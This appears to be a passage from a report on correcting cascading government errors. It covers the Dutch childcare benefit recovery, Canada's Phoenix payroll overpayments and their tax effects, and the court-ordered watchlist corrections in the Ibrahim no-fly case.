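Officials passed some of this information to other public bodies. Much less is known about what those bodies did with it, so even after the register closed, it was unclear what had happened to the copies. The recovery operation for parents deals mostly with money and does not include tracing those copies.

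The recovery operation does cover the consequences of a related fraud label. The tax authority had refused payment plans or debt settlements to people it wrongly accused of intent or gross negligence. About 4,800 people with debts for rent, healthcare or child benefits have received a payment for this reason, according to the finance ministry's progress report on the recovery (Ministerie van Financiën, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen*, 2026). They did not have to apply, because the recovery organisation already knew who they were.

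### A flat payment, then a full assessment

In December 2020 the government promised at least 30,000 euros to every parent it recognised as a victim of the childcare benefit scandal. Parents had until the end of 2023 to apply. A new recovery organisation made a quick check of the files and paid the parents who passed. A caseworker later did a full assessment, which covered the records year by year and the parent's own account.

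Under the full assessment, the parent gets the benefit back, plus two sums. The first, for financial loss, is 25 percent of the amount wrongly taken or withheld. The second, for distress, is 500 euros for each half-year between the first bad news about the benefit and the assessment decision. If the total is below 30,000 euros, the parent still gets 30,000.

The quick first check missed about a third of the parents whom the recovery organisation had recognised by the end of 2025 (about 14,740 of 43,753).

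### Pausing and cancelling public debts

As soon as a parent applied, Dutch public creditors paused collection of all the parent's debts to them from before 1 January 2021. Unlike the Robodebt freeze, this did not depend on separating unlawful debts from lawful ones.

If the recovery organisation recognised the parent, the creditors cancelled these debts, except for criminal penalties and debts that arose from abuse or fraud. The parent did not have to do anything. Nobody had to trace whether a particular student debt was related to childcare benefit, so the creditors also cancelled debts that would have existed anyway.

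By the end of 2025, public bodies had cancelled 1.06 billion euros in debt. The tax authority and the benefits office cancelled about 515 million of this, and the student finance agency another 479 million.

Debts that do not qualify for cancellation fall due again once the full assessment is over. The benefits office had paused collection for about 104,000 people, including partners, and had restarted it for some 64,000 of them by the end of 2025. It could not yet restart collection for another 20,500, mostly because they were still in other recovery procedures or needed individual treatment. The office contacts people before restarting collection and plans to visit vulnerable parents at home if it cannot reach them by phone.

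### Paying private creditors

The state could cancel debts that parents owed to it, but not debts they owed to other creditors, such as landlords, so it paid those. Sociale Banken Nederland (SBN), an association of non-profit credit banks, runs the repayment scheme. Parents submit their debts within six months of being recognised, and SBN pays the creditors directly. By the end of 2025, 21,227 parents had submitted about 242,000 debts, an average of more than eleven each. SBN had paid 215.8 million euros on behalf of 15,502 of these parents.

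The scheme covers arrears that arose and fell due between 1 January 2006 and 1 June 2021. It does not pay the rest of a loan unless the lender demanded the whole sum in that period. Loans from friends and relatives qualify only if a court judgment or a notarial deed confirms them. The Ministerie van Financiën explains that it is usually impossible to tell which part of an informal loan is overdue.

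Parents who had already paid their arrears could get the money back only if they had used their compensation to pay, or if they had paid after wrongly failing the first check. Those who had paid before any compensation arrived got nothing from this scheme. SBN had reimbursed 1,352 of the 4,868 parents who asked.

SBN also looks for debts that parents have not submitted. Bailiffs send it a monthly list of unpaid court claims, and its staff phone the parents concerned. An emergency procedure for 242 parents prevented evictions and the seizure of household goods over debts that the scheme covered.

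The Dutch government cannot force foreign creditors to pause collection or accept its rules, although it has made arrangements with the Belgian authorities. In some countries, a parent who receives compensation may also lose social benefits because the authorities there count the money as wealth.

### Assessing the actual damage

Some parents lost a job, a home or their health, and 30,000 euros fell far short of covering those losses. A commission on actual damage was supposed to examine such cases one by one. It had issued only 1,403 opinions by the end of 2025, and the Ministry of Finance estimated that clearing its queue would take at least another ten to twenty years.

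The government has therefore moved most claims to two quicker routes, both of which use the same list of fixed amounts for different kinds of harm. At SGH, a foundation that Princess Laurentien set up, a volunteer or employee writes down the parents' story, and the foundation bases its offer on that account. In MijnHerstel, an online government service that opened in December 2025, parents themselves indicate which kinds of harm they suffered.

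Parents whose losses exceed the fixed amounts can ask for an individual calculation. They have to show that the benefit problems plausibly caused each loss, and how large it was. A parent who lost a business in 2013 may no longer have the accounts, and several other problems may have contributed to the business's failure.

### Payments to children

Children of recognised parents receive up to 10,000 euros, depending on their age on 1 July 2023. They do not have to prove any loss. By the end of 2025 the recovery organisation had paid 115,368 of the 122,715 children it knew about. Some of the remaining children were hard to reach because the organisation had no address for them or did not know who had custody.

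Student debt is harder to deal with, because some young people borrowed when their parents could no longer support them. The Ministerie van Financiën treats this as part of the parents' lost income and compensates the parents, so the borrowers depend on their parents to pass the money on.

Many young people with debts do not ask for help. The tax authority, the recovery organisation and the municipalities therefore shared data once to find those in arrears. The 150 municipalities surveyed had reached, on average, 56 percent of the young people they had not known about before.

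The hardest decisions to reverse are those that placed children in care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the government said it would not reassess all these cases for now, although it had promised to. Money cannot reverse such a decision, and only the child protection authorities and the courts can reopen it.

### One family's debts

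In a hypothetical case, the tax authority orders a couple in March 2014 to repay 12,000 euros. They borrow 10,000 euros from a bank and 2,000 from an aunt to pay it. The loan instalments strain their budget, and in 2019 they fall 2,100 euros behind on rent and miss 900 euros in instalments. The bank reports the missed payments to the credit registry, and another bank later refuses them a mortgage. The recovery organisation recognises them as victims in 2022, when 3,000 euros of the loan is not yet due, and completes the full assessment in March 2024.

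The assessment comes to 25,000 euros, made up of the 12,000 being returned, 3,000 for financial loss and 10,000 for twenty half-years of distress. Because this is below the minimum of 30,000, the couple receive 30,000.

| Item | Part of the operation that reaches it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 euros reclaimed | Flat payment and full assessment | Repaid with compensation |
| 2,100 euros in rent arrears | Private-debt scheme | SBN pays the landlord |
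| 900 euros in missed instalments | Private-debt scheme | SBN pays the bank |
| 3,000 euros of the loan not yet due | No debt scheme | The couple pay it from their compensation |
| 2,000 euros owed to the aunt | No debt scheme without a deed or judgment | The couple pay it from their compensation |
| Refused mortgage | Damages route, if it caused a loss | Possible compensation, but no mortgage |
| Credit registration | None | Stays until it expires or the bank removes it |

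It is reasonable to expect the couple to repay the aunt themselves, since the assessment has returned the money they borrowed from her. But if the bank had demanded the whole loan in 2020, SBN would have paid off the remaining balance too, and the couple would still have received 30,000 euros. Families who kept up most of their payments can therefore end up with less than families who defaulted.

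The couple's credit registration remains for a different reason. SBN's payment ends the arrears, but the registry also records that they occurred, and the operation has no step for removing that entry. The entry is accurate because the couple did miss the payments, so a right to correct inaccurate data, such as the one in European data protection law, is of little use to them. They have to persuade the bank that the entry is unfair, and the bank that refused the mortgage may never learn why they fell behind.

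### Progress, cost and end date

The recovery organisation has nearly finished deciding who was a victim, but most of the claims for further damage are still open.

| Measure | Latest official figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Parents who applied | 69,577 | 31 December 2025 |
| Assessments completed, including 9,062 people who declined a full one | 69,218 | 31 December 2025 |
| Recognised victims | 43,753 | 31 December 2025 |
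| Average award after assessment | 40,418 euros | 31 December 2025 |
| Parents compensated for further damage | 3,348 | 31 December 2025 |
| Claims for further damage | More than 20,000, with 26,000 expected | 1 June 2026 |
| Budget for 2020 to 2028 | 11.3 billion euros | December 2025 |

The government wants to finish all financial compensation by the end of 2027. That depends largely on SGH, which was completing about 300 claims a month in September 2026 and needed to complete at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). MijnHerstel can make an offer within a month, about three times as fast as SGH, but four in five parents choose SGH. In October the government was expected to miss its deadline. Palmen told parliament that a year's delay would cost about 200 million euros, according to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil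 concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026).

Parents can claim a penalty payment when the recovery organisation misses a legal deadline for a decision. By the end of 2025, the organisation had paid out 59 million euros in these penalties. In June 2026, the Council of State concluded that they no longer worked as an incentive to decide on time.

Practical help will continue after the payments end. Municipalities help families with money, housing, care, family life and work, and the government intends to accept new requests until 1 September 2027. The government's bill, sent to parliament in October 2026, would clarify the steps and time limits and give parents abroad the same conditions (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

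### The dispute over flat payments

A flat payment reaches people quickly and does not require them to document losses from ten years ago. The commission's queue shows how slow the alternative was. But the Dutch payment, at 30,000 euros, was far larger than Robodebt's fixed payments, and it attracted many applications that failed. About 25,000 applicants were not recognised. People who had no children or had never received childcare benefit filed 277 objections to refusals with the recovery organisation. Publicity probably brought in applicants too, and each one took up staff time.

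The sharper accusation is that the government recognised too many people as victims. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received 30,000 euros or more, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). That would total at least 600 million euros. Drawing on seven people closely involved in the assessments and on internal emails and memos, NRC found that senior officials and politicians had ignored warnings and that the extra cases had delayed help for real victims.

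The disagreement is about old letters. The tax authority had stopped some parents' benefit because, by its account, they had not replied to requests for documents. When the recovery organisation could not show that anyone had sent the requests, it could treat the stop as a sign of bias. A database of sent and received letters existed, and government auditors have since concluded that it is reliable.

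Palmen called NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. She argued that the database shows that a standard letter went out but not whether or how the parent answered, and that officials may have been biased in other ways. She also told parliament she could not say how many parents had been recognised because of missing letters, since nobody had recorded this as a separate ground. Her objection weakens NRC's figure, but the government has no better one. She has ruled out new assessments, which would cause unrest and delay, and parents will not have to repay anything.

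A mistaken recognition costs well over 30,000 euros, because recognition also cancels a parent's public debts, pays off private arrears and entitles each child to a payment. In this respect it works like a root record. The awards from the assessments total about 1.8 billion euros, less than a sixth of the total budget, so most of the money goes to what follows from recognition and to running the operation. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026), an annual review by the national audit office, also notes how much staff the finance ministry needs to repair past errors while it continues to collect taxes and pay benefits.

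A flat payment also has little relation to a person's losses. About 61 percent of recognised parents were awarded no more than 30,000 euros, which could be several times the original debt for those with small reclaims. About two thirds of the parents who settled with SGH after its pilot phase received more than 60,000 euros on top of their earlier compensation. These parents had sought further damages, so they are not typical, but many waited years for most of their money.

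The speed of the first payment is worth keeping, but it would have been safer to make that payment an advance that did not automatically give access to every other scheme, with a closer check before the larger benefits followed. Palmen is now exploring whether the letter database can limit this accumulation of benefits in later schemes, although the recovery organisation has already assessed almost everyone.

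## Canada's Phoenix payroll system: pay errors that reach tax and pensions

Canada's federal government pays its employees through Phoenix. After its launch in 2016, the system paid many of them too much, too little or nothing at all. Australia could abandon income averaging and then repair the old debts, but a government cannot stop paying its staff. Every two weeks, therefore, payday brings new errors while advisers are still correcting earlier ones, and any salary that is still wrong does more damage.

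According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026), Phoenix paid about C$38 billion to more than 430,000 current and former public servants in the 2024–25 financial year. That year, nine years after Phoenix launched, 29 percent of employees had an error in their basic pay or acting pay (extra money for temporarily doing a more senior job).

### Why Phoenix produced so many errors

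Phoenix calculates an employee's earnings from salary, overtime, allowances and leave, then deducts amounts such as income tax and pension contributions. The government customised Phoenix to apply its unusually complicated pay rules automatically, but staff still had to process some kinds of pay by hand.

The government reorganised payroll work while it changed the software. It cut about 1,200 pay adviser positions in 46 departments and agencies and replaced them with 550 positions, 460 of them for pay advisers, at a new Pay Centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick.

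A change in someone's pay now passes through two organisations, the employee's department and the Pay Centre. The employee or a manager sends the Pay Centre a form by post, email or fax. The department enters some of the data in its own personnel system, which feeds Phoenix, and an adviser at the Pay Centre enters the rest. Phoenix calculates the pay, and the department authorises the payment. If either organisation is late, Phoenix pays the old amount. For example, someone who has started unpaid leave may keep receiving a salary.

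About two thirds of the errors that auditors found in 2024–25 came from data entry mistakes and one third from processing delays, so faster software alone would not have prevented most of them.

### What one wrong payment changes

Every Canadian employer reports an employee's annual income and deductions on a tax slip called a T4. The slip shows what the employer actually paid in the calendar year, even if the amount was wrong, as the Government of Canada's *2017 Tax Implications of Phoenix payroll issues* explains. The Canada Revenue Agency uses that income to assess tax and to calculate the child benefit and the sales-tax credit. If nobody corrects an overpayment within the year, the error is therefore copied onto the slip, which can raise a parent's tax and lead to a derived decision to reduce her child benefit.

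Phoenix errors also affect deductions. According to the Government of Canada's *How public service pay works*, public servants contribute to their pension plan at a lower rate until they reach a yearly threshold and at a higher rate for the rest of the year. If Phoenix treats an overpayment as ordinary salary, the employee may move to the higher rate too early. Union representatives for prison officers also testified that Phoenix had failed to collect some members' dues, according to *Union of Canadian Correctional Officers v. Treasury Board* (2025), a Federal Public Sector Labour Relations and Employment Board ruling on how the government recovered overpayments.

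### Repaying money that went to the tax agency

An employer deducts tax and contributions from an overpayment as it would from regular salary, so the employee receives only part of it. Under the old tax rules, an employee who repaid in a later year had to repay the full gross amount.

The Government of Canada's *Proposed Changes to the Treatment of Amounts Withheld on Salary Overpayments* (2019) gives the example of David, who earned 50,000 dollars in 2018 and received an extra 3,000 by mistake. His employer sent 700 dollars of the overpayment to the tax agency, and the other 2,300 reached his bank account. The employer noticed the error in 2020.

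| | Old rule (gross) | New rule (net) |
|---|---|---|
| David repays his employer | 3,000 dollars | 2,300 dollars |
| The tax agency refunds David | 700 dollars | Nothing |
| The tax agency returns to the employer | Nothing | 700 dollars |

David ends up even in both cases, but under the old rule he had to pay back 700 dollars he had never received and wait for the tax agency to return it. Real sums could be much larger. The biggest item in one recovery letter, to a prison officer named Maryse Perreault, was 30,503.66 dollars gross but only 22,815.95 net. The claim was for the net amount. Under a gross claim, she would have had to pay almost 7,700 dollars more and wait for a refund.

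The government announced the new rule in January 2019, and Parliament has since passed it. It covers overpayments made after 2015 because of a clerical, administrative or system error. It applies only if the employee repays, or arranges to repay, within three years after the end of the year of the error, and the employer has not already issued a corrected tax slip.

Even then, some people repay more than the net amount. According to the Government of Canada's *Salary overpayments made in error*, these are employees who would have paid the yearly maximum in employment insurance premiums and contributions to the Canada Pension Plan, the public pension scheme, anyway. Suppose a better-paid colleague of David's had the same overpayment, and 150 of the 700 dollars went to these two schemes. Without the error, the employer would have deducted that 150 from one of her later pays. She has already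 had the benefit of it, so she repays it on top of the net amount, 2,450 dollars in total.

The Canada Revenue Agency's *Correcting Salary Overpayments* sets out the paperwork that the employer must still complete. For a net repayment, the employer leaves the overpayment off the tax slip or, if it has already issued the slip, sends an amended one that reduces both the salary and the deductions. The agency then tells the employer how much it can subtract from its next tax remittance. For a gross repayment, the amended slip reduces the salary but keeps the original deductions, so the employee gets a refund when the agency reassesses their tax return. The employer can reclaim its own pension and insurance contributions on a separate form.

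If the amended slip arrives more than three years after the employee's original tax assessment, the employee has to ask the tax agency to reassess the return, according to the Government of Canada's *Overpayments on your public service pay* (2025). In Quebec, the province's own tax agency also has to make a reassessment.

The payroll office is years behind, so it can miss the three-year limit. The Government of Canada's *Civilian Employees* (2020), written for defence staff, warned that anyone overpaid in 2016 would have to repay the gross amount if Phoenix recorded the overpayment after 2019. In September 2025, about a fifth of the transactions in the Pay Centre's backlog were more than four years old. If one of them reveals an overpayment, the employee will probably have to repay the gross amount because of the office's delay.

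### Why corrections wait for each other

Suppose an employee temporarily takes on a more senior job in May, but staff do not enter the change until August, six pay periods later. They then have to recalculate pay for all six periods, including any overtime, because overtime rates depend on salary. If she also won a promotion in July, her new salary may depend on the one before it. If she has since changed departments, the new one cannot pay her correctly until someone enters the promotion. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada confirms that the later staff process a change, the more complex it becomes and the longer it takes.

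Between 2017 and 2020, Phoenix by design created an overpayment when acting pay was entered late. For example, suppose an employee who normally earned 2,500 dollars per pay period should have earned 2,800 in an acting job for six periods. Phoenix would treat the 15,000 dollars of regular pay she had received as an overpayment, issue 16,800 dollars in acting pay, and recover the 15,000 from it. She would receive the missing 1,800 dollars, but the statistics would show a recovered overpayment of 15,000 dollars even though the government had underpaid her.

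These "administrative" overpayments inflate the official totals. *Phoenix Salary Overpayments* (2024), a briefing from Public Services and Procurement Canada, which runs Phoenix, reports 3.4 billion dollars in overpayments to about 453,600 people from the launch to June 2024. About 2.87 billion dollars of this had been recovered, but the department does not say how much of the recovered amount was administrative. The 530 million dollars that about 121,500 people still owed is a better guide to the remaining problem.

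An employee who acknowledges an overpayment and chooses a flexible repayment plan starts repaying only after the government has paid them everything it owes and has paid the correct salary three times in a row. This spares people from repaying one error while another is still affecting their pay, but someone whose pay keeps going wrong may owe the money for years.

### The backlog and the replacement system

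On 30 September 2025, the backlog contained 233,653 pay transactions affecting 133,619 employees. It had fallen from 410,270 in April 2023, but 66 percent of the remaining transactions were more than a year old and 7 percent were more than six years old. The department had aimed to clear everything older than a year by March 2026, but had already indicated in its reports that it would miss the target.

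More recent government figures leave out time and transactions that the auditors included. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) states that by 25 March 2026 the number of transactions waiting at the Pay Centre had fallen by 412,000, or 65 percent, since January 2018, which implies that about 220,000 were still waiting. CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station, reported that the government's website gave 233,000 backlog transactions on 28 January, 45 percent of them more than a year old. Some of the apparent improvement in age since September may come from the difference in method.

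When the department measures how quickly it handles cases, it doesn't count the time it spends waiting for documents from other departments or checking its advisers' work. An employee may therefore wait months on a case that the department records as on time.

The government is replacing Phoenix and 30 separate personnel systems with Dayforce. The preliminary cost estimate is more than 4.2 billion dollars, excluding departments' own costs of moving to the new system. The department plans to move the first three organisations in 2027 and all organisations by 31 March 2031. Until it shortened the schedule in January 2026, it had planned to finish in 2034.

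The auditors concluded that the government was managing the project in a way that could deliver accurate and timely pay, but warned that the shorter schedule leaves less time to test Dayforce and clear the backlog. Any uncorrected errors could pass into the new system. The department has therefore concentrated on the three organisations that will move first. Between April and September 2025, it reduced the backlog at Shared Services Canada, one of the three, by 61 percent, but reduced the backlog at the departments moving later by 21 percent. Those departments could have older cases when they move.

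The government had hoped to simplify the pay rules before buying another system to apply them. By September 2025 it had not reached agreement with the unions on most of the changes, so custom additions to Dayforce will cost it almost 4 million dollars a year.

Job cuts will add to the work. CFJC Today's *Phoenix pay errors continue to haunt public service a decade after launch* reports that the government plans to eliminate about 40,000 positions from a peak of 368,000. In that article, a union president argued that departures and transfers are the kinds of cases Phoenix has handled badly, and he feared mistakes in severance pay and pensions. To prepare for the departures, the department extended the contracts of 750 to 800 temporary Pay Centre staff until the end of 2026, according to HR Reporter's *Feds extend 800 term contracts*.

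### Recovery letters before a full check

The government regards recovering overpayments as a duty to taxpayers, but at first it was cautious about recovering those caused by Phoenix. From 2018, staff could not ask an employee for any money until they had reconciled the employee's file, which means checking the whole pay history for missing or wrong transactions.

In October 2021 the Treasury Board, the public servants' legal employer, dropped this requirement for overpayments from 2016 and 2017. A federal law gives the government six years to recover such debts, and checking every file first would have taken too long. The new letters asked employees to acknowledge the debt in return for flexible repayment terms. Anyone who did not reply within four weeks would have the money deducted from their pay. *Phoenix overpayments*, a notice from the Public Service Alliance of Canada, a federal union,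 reports that more than 10,000 workers were affected in the first year and that the union expected over 37,000 more letters about overpayments from 2017.

Prison officers described checking these claims. Pascal Lafontaine had kept a table of his overpayments and calculated that the government was asking for almost 7,000 dollars too much. He could not find the letter's "cheque numbers" in his bank statements because they were Phoenix's internal transaction numbers. The government asked Benoit Gervais to return an emergency advance of more than 1,700 dollars, which he had received in 2016 when his pay was zero. He found no sign in his pay stubs that his regular pay for that period had ever arrived.

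In May 2022 Perreault received a letter saying that she owed $24,599.82. She hired an accountant and disputed the sum, but her pay fell by about half in June, before the four weeks were over. In October the Pay Centre told her that it would start deductions because she had not replied, although she had sent the form twice. By June 2023 the claim for the same year had grown to more than $29,000.

In November 2025 the Federal Public Sector Labour Relations and Employment Board ruled that the government should have verified that each debt existed and was the right amount before taking steps to recover it. The officers' collective agreement entitles them to accurate pay, and a mistaken deduction would leave them with less than they had earned. The official who had led work on the new procedure admitted that an employee could acknowledge an overpayment and then learn, after staff reconciled the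 file, that there had never been one.

Acknowledging a debt can also restart the six-year period. Of the letters to employees that were in evidence, only one explained this. The board called the letters clearly inadequate but did not formally decide whether they were misleading. It also left open whether the limit is six years or, under some provincial laws, two.

The board accepted that the government was in a difficult position, since millions of dollars were about to become unrecoverable. But the government had not shown that keeping the earlier procedure would have breached its duty to taxpayers. The new procedure saved time by passing the checking to employees, who had less information than the Pay Centre and only four weeks to do it. An agreement that paused the time limit without confirming the debt might have protected both sides.

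The ruling covers prison officers, and many of their individual complaints were on hold until the board decided. The board declared the procedure inconsistent with their agreement but did not order the government to change its current practice, partly because the Pay Centre appeared to have revised its letters since 2022. Disputing an overpayment still does not entitle employees to defer repayment, and deductions may begin anyway, according to the Government of Canada's *Overpayments on your public service pay*, last updated in July 2025.

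### Damages and former employees

The government signed damages agreements over Phoenix with federal unions in 2019 and 2020. The 2020 agreement with PSAC compensates workers for hardship between 2016 and 2020 and includes a separate process for people who suffered severe effects. In *Government downplays Phoenix pay system failures while workers continue to suffer*, PSAC asks to extend the agreement to cover April 2020 onward because the errors have continued.

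Employees with severe claims can take them to the Federal Public Sector Labour Relations and Employment Board, which also hears disputes over recovered pay. The board's *Adjudication Processes for Phoenix-related Grievances* (2026) describes a separate procedure for each, so a person with both problems may have to pursue two cases about the same payroll error.

The government can't recover overpayments from former public servants through salary deductions. It has referred some of these debts to the tax agency and private debt collectors, according to PSAC, which is challenging the practice as unlawful. Some of the debts are ten years old. Former employees have received letters warning that the sums will be added to their tax accounts, where a disputed payroll entry would become a tax debt.

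## The Ibrahim case: tracing a watchlist error through government databases

In January 2014 a federal judge in California ordered several US agencies to search their terrorist watchlists for a mistaken entry about Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian scholar, delete or correct it wherever they found it, and swear that they had done so. Nine years earlier the FBI had mistakenly put her on the no-fly list, which names people airlines must not let board. Her lawsuit, *Ibrahim v. Department of Homeland Security*, was the first no-fly case to reach trial, according to *Decision in first "no-fly" trial finally unsealed*, an article on Papers, Please!, a website that campaigns against travel restrictions.

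Canadian public servants could at least see from their payslips that something was wrong. The US government does not tell people when it puts them on a watchlist, and they may never find out unless an airline turns them away.

### A form filled in the wrong way round

In November 2004 Ibrahim was studying for a doctorate at Stanford University on a student visa. Kevin Kelley, an FBI agent in San Jose, filled in a form to nominate her for several watchlists. The form asked him to tick the lists on which she should not appear, but he ticked the lists he wanted her on.

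According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Order for Relief* (2014), Kelley meant to put Ibrahim on the selectee list (whose members may fly after extra screening), in the State Department's visa database (CLASS), and on lists exported to Canada and Australia. The boxes he ticked excluded her from all of these and placed her on the no-fly list and in a border inspection database. Kelley learned of his mistake in September 2013, when he gave pretrial testimony.

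The first error was therefore human, and the later errors followed from the listing. The Terrorist Screening Center, a multi-agency body that the FBI administers, keeps a central database of known and suspected terrorists. Each entry specifies which lists the person belongs on, and the system exports the entry to those lists. Ibrahim's entry in this database was the root record, and the no-fly list held a copy.

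On 2 January 2005 Ibrahim went to San Francisco airport to fly to a conference in Hawaii. The airline found her on the no-fly list, had to deny her boarding, and called the police, who handcuffed her and held her for about two hours. She was recovering from surgery and had asked for a wheelchair. Paramedics had to come to give her medication.

### Off the no-fly list, but without a visa

At about the same time, the Screening Center decided that Ibrahim did not belong on the no-fly list and removed her. She flew to Hawaii the next day, but with a red boarding pass that marked her for extra screening. She was still in the screening database, on the selectee list and in CLASS. It is unclear from the findings how she came to be on the last two, since Kelley's form had excluded her from both.

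On 3 January a State Department official wrote to a colleague about a group of visas waiting to be revoked. The cases came from the FBI's file on gangs and terrorist organisations and contained "virtually no derogatory information". The visa office would have had to call every agent to learn why the FBI was investigating each person. It did not have time, so it decided that the existence of an investigation was reason enough to revoke a visa.

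Ibrahim's case was in that stack, and the department revoked her visa on 31 January. It then added its own record to CLASS to warn consular officers that she might be inadmissible. When the embassy in Kuala Lumpur asked about the case, an official replied that the idea was to "revoke first and resolve the issues later", and guessed that Ibrahim would probably qualify for a new visa. Ibrahim had flown home to Malaysia after the conference. She learned of the revocation only in March, when she tried to board a flight to visit a seriously ill professor in the United States.

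The revocation was a derived decision because it relied on the FBI's file, but Kelley's wrong ticks may not have caused it. He had meant to send her name to the visa database anyway, so she might have lost the visa even if he had filled in the form correctly. The judge, William Alsup, counted the revocation among the "suspicious adverse effects" that followed the mistake, but noted that the trial record did not explain what information had prompted it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of American court cases, states that the error spread through other databases and caused the revocation, a stronger claim than the findings support.

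Ibrahim applied for a visa again in 2009 and 2013 so that she could attend her court case, and the State Department refused both times. Alsup read the classified information behind these refusals and found that they had a different basis from Kelley's mistaken nomination and that the information, if accurate, justified them.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2019), the government relied on two legal grounds, one for people who have engaged in terrorist activity and one for their spouses and children. The government had conceded at trial that Ibrahim was not, and never had been, a threat to national security. Alsup pointed out that some of the legal grounds do not require the applicant to be a threat, but outsiders cannot check that explanation while the evidence is secret.

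### Nine years of changing entries

Ibrahim's status changed repeatedly during the litigation, often without any explanation in the trial record.

| Date | Change | Reason in the findings |
|---|---|---|
| November 2004 | Entry in the screening database, export to the no-fly list and a border database | Kelley's nomination, with the wrong lists ticked |
| January 2005 | Removal from the no-fly list | She should not have been on it |
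| December 2005 | Removal from the selectee list, addition to the lists for Canada and Australia | None |
| September 2006 | Removal from the screening database | No reasonable suspicion of terrorism |
| March 2007 | Return to the screening database | None |
| May 2007 | Removal from the screening database | None |
| October 2009 | Return to the screening database, export to CLASS and a border database | A secret exception to the reasonable-suspicion standard |

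In February 2006 a government agent asked for Ibrahim's removal from every watchlist because the case was closed and had no link to terrorism. Her entry stayed in the screening database for another seven months. The trial record does not show whether the other lists that had received her entry also deleted it.

Another mistake occurred during the trial, in December 2013, when Ibrahim's daughter, an American citizen and a listed witness, was due to fly in from Kuala Lumpur. Screening staff matched her to a database record meant only for judging whether foreigners may enter the United States. Border officials saw within six minutes that she appeared to be a citizen, but the airline still received an email headed "possible no board request", and she did not travel. The government corrected her record the next day. The judge offered to reopen the trial for her testimony, but her mother's lawyers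 declined.

### An order to search ten databases

The government argued that it had already corrected the 2004 mistake. Alsup doubted that it had found every trace, and he compared the lingering errors to "a bad credit report that will never go away". Correcting the screening database would not automatically have erased data already exported from it. The State Department maintains CLASS separately, for example, so a wrong entry sent there in 2004 could remain after the screening database was corrected.

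His order named ten databases and lists, including the screening database, the classified database behind it, CLASS, the no-fly list and the lists for Canada and Australia. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California required the government to take these steps by 15 April 2014:

1. Search all of them for entries identifying Ibrahim.
2. Delete every reference to Kelley's mistaken designations, or add a correction in the same paragraph stating that they were wrong and that nobody should rely on them for any purpose.
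3. File declarations under oath that describe in detail what officials had done with each watchlist.

If agencies still wanted to list Ibrahim, they had to nominate her again, correctly, rather than substitute the lists Kelley had meant to choose.

The order let agencies choose between deletion and annotation. Deletion leaves nothing for an official to misread, but also no warning if an old copy of the entry comes back from another system. An annotation preserves the history and explains it, but the person's name stays in a terrorism file. A correction in the same paragraph as the error is hard for a human reader to miss, but software that reads only the list codes could still skip it.

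Ibrahim could not inspect the databases herself, so the sworn declarations gave her someone who could be held responsible for saying whether the records had been corrected. Alsup reasoned that if the government had already corrected them, checking again would do no harm. AI agents that repair their own mistakes will have to supply proof similar to these declarations.

The government did not appeal. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice of Compliance with the Court's January 14, 2014 Order* (2014), officials from the FBI, the Screening Center, the Department of Homeland Security, the State Department and the National Counterterrorism Center signed declarations. The FBI also told Ibrahim in writing that she was not on the no-fly list. Papers, Please!'s *FBI tells Dr. Ibrahim she's not on the "no-fly" list* (2014) describes this as the first time the government had officially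 told anyone their status. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence had earlier sworn that telling her would harm national security.

The search covered more systems than any other correction described so far, but the order bound only American agencies, so it could not make Canada or Australia search their own files. It also did not require the agencies to notify recipients, as European data protection law does. The order dealt only with the 2004 designations. The 2009 entry rested on other information, so the agencies could comply fully and still leave Ibrahim in the screening database and in CLASS.

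### Why the redress letter was inadequate

Ibrahim had tried to correct her records without going to court. In March 2005 she sent the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees airport screening, a form for travellers who believed the government had wrongly stopped them. The Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (TRIP) replaced this procedure in 2007.

The agency told her a year later that it had corrected records "where it has been determined that a correction to records is warranted". That statement would have been true even if it had changed none. She was still in the screening database on the date of the letter.

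Alsup held that this fell short of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Ibrahim could not tell from the letter whether her files had contained errors or whether every database that received them had been corrected.

The Screening Center's complaint process was also unlikely to catch an error like Kelley's. Its staff review existing records, do no new fieldwork, and may or may not contact the agency that nominated the person. A reviewer who looked only at the form could not tell from the ticked boxes that the agent had meant the opposite. Someone noticed in January 2005 that Ibrahim did not belong on the no-fly list, but Kelley did not hear of his mistake for more than eight years. The findings mention no check of other forms he had filled in.

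Other errors were common at the time. Alsup cited a 2007 Department of Justice audit in which 38 percent of the 105 records examined contained errors or inconsistencies that the Screening Center's own checks had missed. A review of the no-fly list that ended in January 2007 concluded that it should shrink from 71,872 records to 34,230. Of 388 redress complaints closed between January 2005 and February 2007, 20 percent led to the person's removal from the watchlist. This is not the error rate for the whole list, because people who complain are not a random sample. It does show that the redress system could remove names, but Ibrahim objected that the system would not tell people what it had done.

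### What it took to win

The judge's summary of the case, *Public Notice and Summary of Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2014), sets two conditions for this remedy. The person must have suffered a concrete action that a court can review, such as being refused boarding, and must show that a government error caused it. Someone who merely suspects they are on a list cannot demand a search.

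Ibrahim met the second condition because the government admitted its mistake after eight years of litigation, including two appeals. One of her expert witnesses, writing in Just Security's *A Terrorist Watchlist Error Revealed*, warned that later cases would be harder because the government presumably makes most listings on purpose. Alsup left open whether people in those cases have a right to see the evidence against them.

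Ibrahim's lawyers worked without charging her. In October 2014 the court awarded them about $455,000 in fees and expenses, but the appeals court found in 2019 that the lower court had wrongly reduced the fees. The two sides were still arguing over the amount in October 2020, according to the Clearinghouse.

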